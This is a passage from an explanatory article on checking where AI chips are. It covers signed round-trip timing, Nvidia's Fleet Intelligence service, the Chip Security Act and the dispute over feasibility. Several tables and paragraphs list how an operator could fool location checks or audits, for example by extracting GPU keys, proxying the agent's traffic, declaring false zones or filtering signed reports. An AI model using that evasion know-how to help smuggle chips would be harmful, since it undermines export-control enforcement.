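| 50 ms | 54.8 ms | Within 480 km | Yes |
| 60 ms | 64.8 ms | Within 1,480 km | Yes |
| 80 ms | 84.8 ms | Within 3,480 km | No |

The verifier in this example can tolerate about 21 milliseconds of unexplained delay and still rule out Shenzhen. That is ample for network delays but may be tight for a small control processor that also runs other tasks.

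Repeating the measurement helps. Because delays only ever make a chip look farther away, the verifier can keep the fastest reply and ignore the others. If only one reply in ten avoids congestion, the chance that at least one of 50 does is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond in fiber, but up to 50% faster over radio or over laser links between satellites. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km instead of 100 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A 4-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 600 km of Singapore, still far from China.

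The method is much better at ruling out distant countries than at telling neighbors apart. A circle with a 400 km radius around Singapore also covers much of Malaysia and part of Indonesia. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area, since the chip must be where all the circles overlap, but they may still not identify the country if the chip is near a border. The Chinese city of Nanning is only a little over 300 km from Hanoi, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show that a chip was in Vietnam.

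### Why the GPU has to sign the reply

Any computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer a simple message within 4 milliseconds, so a fast reply doesn't show that a particular GPU is there. To check that GPU's location, the verifier has to send it a one-time number and time how long it takes to return the number with a valid signature. Nvidia's GPUs would sign with their attestation key, which the device identity key certifies.

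Timing also reveals when an operator in Kuala Lumpur forwards the number to a chip elsewhere, which attestation alone cannot detect. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the message has to travel from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur, on to Shenzhen and back. That takes at least 28 milliseconds, so the reply arrives too late to prove that the chip is nearby.

An owner who had extracted the chip's keys could still cheat by putting them on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur. The computer might even sign faster than the GPU and so appear closer than it was.

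In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed using response times to locate AI chips. Alphabet may already do something similar. Two sources said the company tracks its own AI chips across its data centers to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so it doesn't have to worry about the chips' owner trying to fool it.

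### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. Nvidia offers it free to the owners, operators and tenants of its data-center GPUs, who can use it to find chips that are overheating, failing or sitting idle. Lambda, a GPU cloud company that tried the service before its general release, praised its failure alerts and reports.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrolls the server with a token from Nvidia's website. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the server appears in the operator's inventory within about five minutes. The agent sends readings from the GPUs and the server to Nvidia's cloud service but cannot change any settings. Nvidia (2026) had published the agent's source code by March 3, 2026, so customers can check what it collects.

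The operator controls how often the agent reports. These are the settings in Nvidia's *Configuration* guide:

| Task | Default | Shortest interval | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health readings | Every minute | 1 second | Yes, by type of data |
| Inventory | Every hour | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Attestation | Every 24 hours | 5 minutes | Yes |

For attestation, the agent collects a signed report from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, Nvidia's checking service, which returns a pass or a fail. The operator can also request a check at any time. Collecting 50 signed replies, as in the earlier calculation, would take 50 days at the default setting and about four hours at the fastest, so a serious location check would probably need its own schedule.

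Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and only outside CC mode. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the company was looking at options for Hopper, but Nvidia's installation guide still lists none. A tenant who rents a B200 and turns on CC mode can attest the GPU in the usual way, but the cloud company's Fleet Intelligence check does not cover it.

The GPU signs only the attestation report. Everything else, including the temperature and utilization figures, comes from software on a server that the operator controls. The agent's source code is public, so a dishonest operator could probably modify it to send false readings. This hardly matters for maintenance, because operators have no reason to falsify readings that help them find faults such as a failing fan.

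### Where the location comes from

According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the inventory report includes each server's city, country, latitude and longitude, its public IP address, its GPUs' serial numbers and the result of the latest attestation. The operator can download a copy digitally signed by Nvidia.

Nvidia has not published its method for determining location. The fullest account is a December 2025 Reuters story, which The Standard carried. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet-based location services. When Tom's Hardware asked about the software at the time, Nvidia described it as a way to monitor a fleet's health and inventory, but did not formally confirm that it could locate chips.

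Nvidia's documents suggest two other possible sources for the location. One is a lookup of the server's public IP address, which many websites use to guess a visitor's country. The other is the operator's own description, a "compute zone" entered when installing the agent. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines compute zones as groups of machines in similar locations, such as one data center or one country. The agent has sent the zone to Nvidia since version 1.4.2.

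| Possible source | Evidence that Nvidia uses it | How an operator could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, with a signature from the GPU | An official described timing, but not whether the GPU signs the timed reply | Extract the GPU's keys |
| Response time of the agent alone | The same statement | Run the agent's side of the exchange on a computer in the declared country |
| IP address lookup | The report has a field for the public IP address | Send the agent's traffic through a server in the declared country |
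| Operator's declaration | The agent passes on a compute zone | Enter a false zone |

Only a timed and signed reply would be hard to fake. Faking an IP address would take a few minutes, because the agent has a standard setting that routes its traffic through another server. Many companies use such settings for ordinary security reasons, so an unexpected IP address wouldn't be strong evidence of smuggling.

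Even if Nvidia times signed replies, what the timing can show depends on where its servers are. From a server in California, Shenzhen is about 11,100 km away and Kuala Lumpur about 13,600 km. A reply from a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would arrive sooner than one from a lawful chip in Kuala Lumpur, so the smuggled chip's new owner could imitate the lawful chip by adding 25 milliseconds of delay. This would be impossible with a server in Singapore, which is much closer to Kuala Lumpur than to Shenzhen. *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, describes the service as comparing response times with a table of expected ones. If that is right, Nvidia needs a server reasonably close to every declared location, because a match measured from a distant server doesn't prove that the chip is where its owner says it is.

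Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes through version 1.9 do not explain how the service fills in its location field, which Nvidia renamed from "geoLocation" to "location" in that version.

### What an auditor would see

Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur has 100 servers with eight B200s each and secretly sends one server to Shenzhen. If an auditor then asks for the inventory report, its contents will depend on what the operator did with the agent.

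| What the operator did | What the report would probably show |
|---|---|
| Left the agent running normally | A new IP address and, if the location method works, a new location |
| Sent the agent's traffic through Kuala Lumpur | The old IP address, and slower replies if Nvidia times them |
| Turned the agent off | A server that has been offline since a certain date |
| Removed the server from the inventory | The date of removal |
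| Never enrolled the server | Nothing |

Nvidia has made it harder to hide the removal of a machine from the service. Since version 1.7, the service can automatically remove machines that have been offline for a period the operator chooses, though this option is off by default. Removed machines stay in the inventory report, and the operator's settings page keeps a record of them. Version 1.8 added a chart showing the share of machines online over the previous ten days. These features suit a company managing its own equipment, but an auditor could also use them to ask about machines that were removed or went offline.

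The evidence doesn't last forever, though. By default, the service keeps data for 365 days, and the operator can change the period.

A report signed by Nvidia can still omit servers, because whoever requests it can limit it to certain dates, compute zones, machine groups or tags, and the operator chooses the zones, groups and tags. The operator in Kuala Lumpur could request a signed report on only the 99 servers still there. An auditor would need to run the search herself, then compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. That comparison is also the only way to notice the server in the last row.

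Nvidia has not published what it does when a machine goes offline permanently. The documented alerts go to the customer, who may be the suspect, through channels such as email or Slack. Nobody outside the company knows whether its staff follow up on missing machines or report them to the government.

The company has also not published how often the service puts a GPU in the wrong country, or whether it has ever detected a diverted chip. If the service gave the wrong country for 1% of 100,000 lawful GPUs, investigators would have to work through 1,000 false alarms and could easily miss a smuggled chip among them.

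### From an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence went from private demonstrations to a condition of business in about a year.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | Nvidia demonstrates the location feature privately |
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces the service as optional |
| By March 2026 | Nvidia publishes the agent's source code |
| May 2026 | General release |
| November 30, 2026 | Nvidia reports more than 100,000 GPUs covered and says it will require the service for non-US neoclouds |

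Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Requiring the service does not contradict Nvidia's earlier denial that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, because the agent is ordinary software on the server. But a non-US neocloud that wants to keep buying from Nvidia may now have little choice about installing it.

In the November announcement, Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promises to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider compliance program as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). The timing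 suggests political pressure, since Nvidia announced the program the day before House members questioned Huang behind closed doors in a session that Mollman reports lasted more than 11 hours.

Nvidia can enforce the requirement to some extent by refusing to sell more GPUs to companies that don't comply. However, the announcement doesn't give a start date or a penalty, or specify whether the requirement covers GPUs already in use.

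The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers so far are equal to about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which includes other companies' chips. Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. It has not said how many of the 100,000 are Hopper or older, for which Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation.

The requirement also covers only non-US neoclouds, which leaves out other buyers such as universities, companies with their own data centers and people who buy second-hand servers. C4ADS found that some restricted chips reach China through universities. The requirement would probably have covered Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, but a smuggler could respond by buying through a different kind of company.

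Some sellers seem willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, said his company would gladly use the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. They now need approval because the Commerce Department issued rules in November 2026 that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Rudometkin worried that the extra step would slow down honest customers who had already passed background checks.

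These licences let the government ask for location evidence before a chip leaves the country. The rules also aim to stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips in other countries, which a location check can't detect.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make checks on exported chips a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. That version would require a "chip security mechanism" to detect illegally diverted chips.

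The text Rehman quotes defines the mechanism broadly, allowing software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Either periodic audits at the buyer's site or location checks based on response time would be enough. The Commerce Department would choose among roughly four options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, lists "company attestations" as another. These are presumably written statements from a company, not signed reports from a chip.

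The bill could therefore become law without any chip's location ever having to be verified. It could also lead to a strict system in which each GPU must respond to a timed message when it comes online. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), MIT Technology Review considers this the hardest option to evade, and a September 2026 publication from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it would also be the most cost-effective.

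The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. The bill also requires only what is practicable, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This would favor methods already in use, such as Fleet Intelligence on Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper GPUs, so the department might have to accept inspections for those instead.

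Hopper still matters because the United States now considers applications to sell the H200, a Hopper chip, to China case by case. A country-level location check would be nearly useless for an H200 sold there lawfully, because the main concern would be that the approved buyer had passed the chip to a military laboratory, perhaps in the same city.

### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

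"Infeasible" is the hardest part of the objection to defend, because Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available two months later and was prepared to require it by the end of November. "Untested" is much fairer, because although customers have used the service on a large scale, there has been no public test in which somebody tried to fool it. A location check that works for honest customers may still fail against a smuggler.

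Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own staff never shared the association's doubts. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

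Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as workable, but other evidence supports him. When he told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips, independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. The signing keys and the attestation procedure already exist. Nvidia would have to add servers in the right places, a way to time signed replies, and a process for dealing with chips that fail or don't answer. None of this looks especially difficult for Blackwell. It is unclear from Foster's account which of the bill's options Nvidia's representatives thought they could carry out, since these range from a written statement to a timed signature.

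Nvidia has changed its position on how serious smuggling is. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent it, the company didn't answer directly, but called the known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. In early December, Huang acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang describes Fleet Intelligence as technology Nvidia developed to help detect and prevent smuggling. He wrote that he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together. The testimony gives no figures on what the service has found. It also does not endorse the Chip Security Act, although Nvidia said in its November announcement that it looked forward to working with Congress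 against smuggling.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. It is one of three chip security bills that Congress may add to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3 for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Members of his committee want these bills, which probably include the Chip Security Act, in the defense bill. If the act passes this month with the House committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require a mechanism, and chips exported before then may never have one.

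Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. In 2025 he described a similar idea to Reuters, in which an unlicensed chip would not start. On chips already sold, either version would depend on owners installing new firmware, as offline licensing would.
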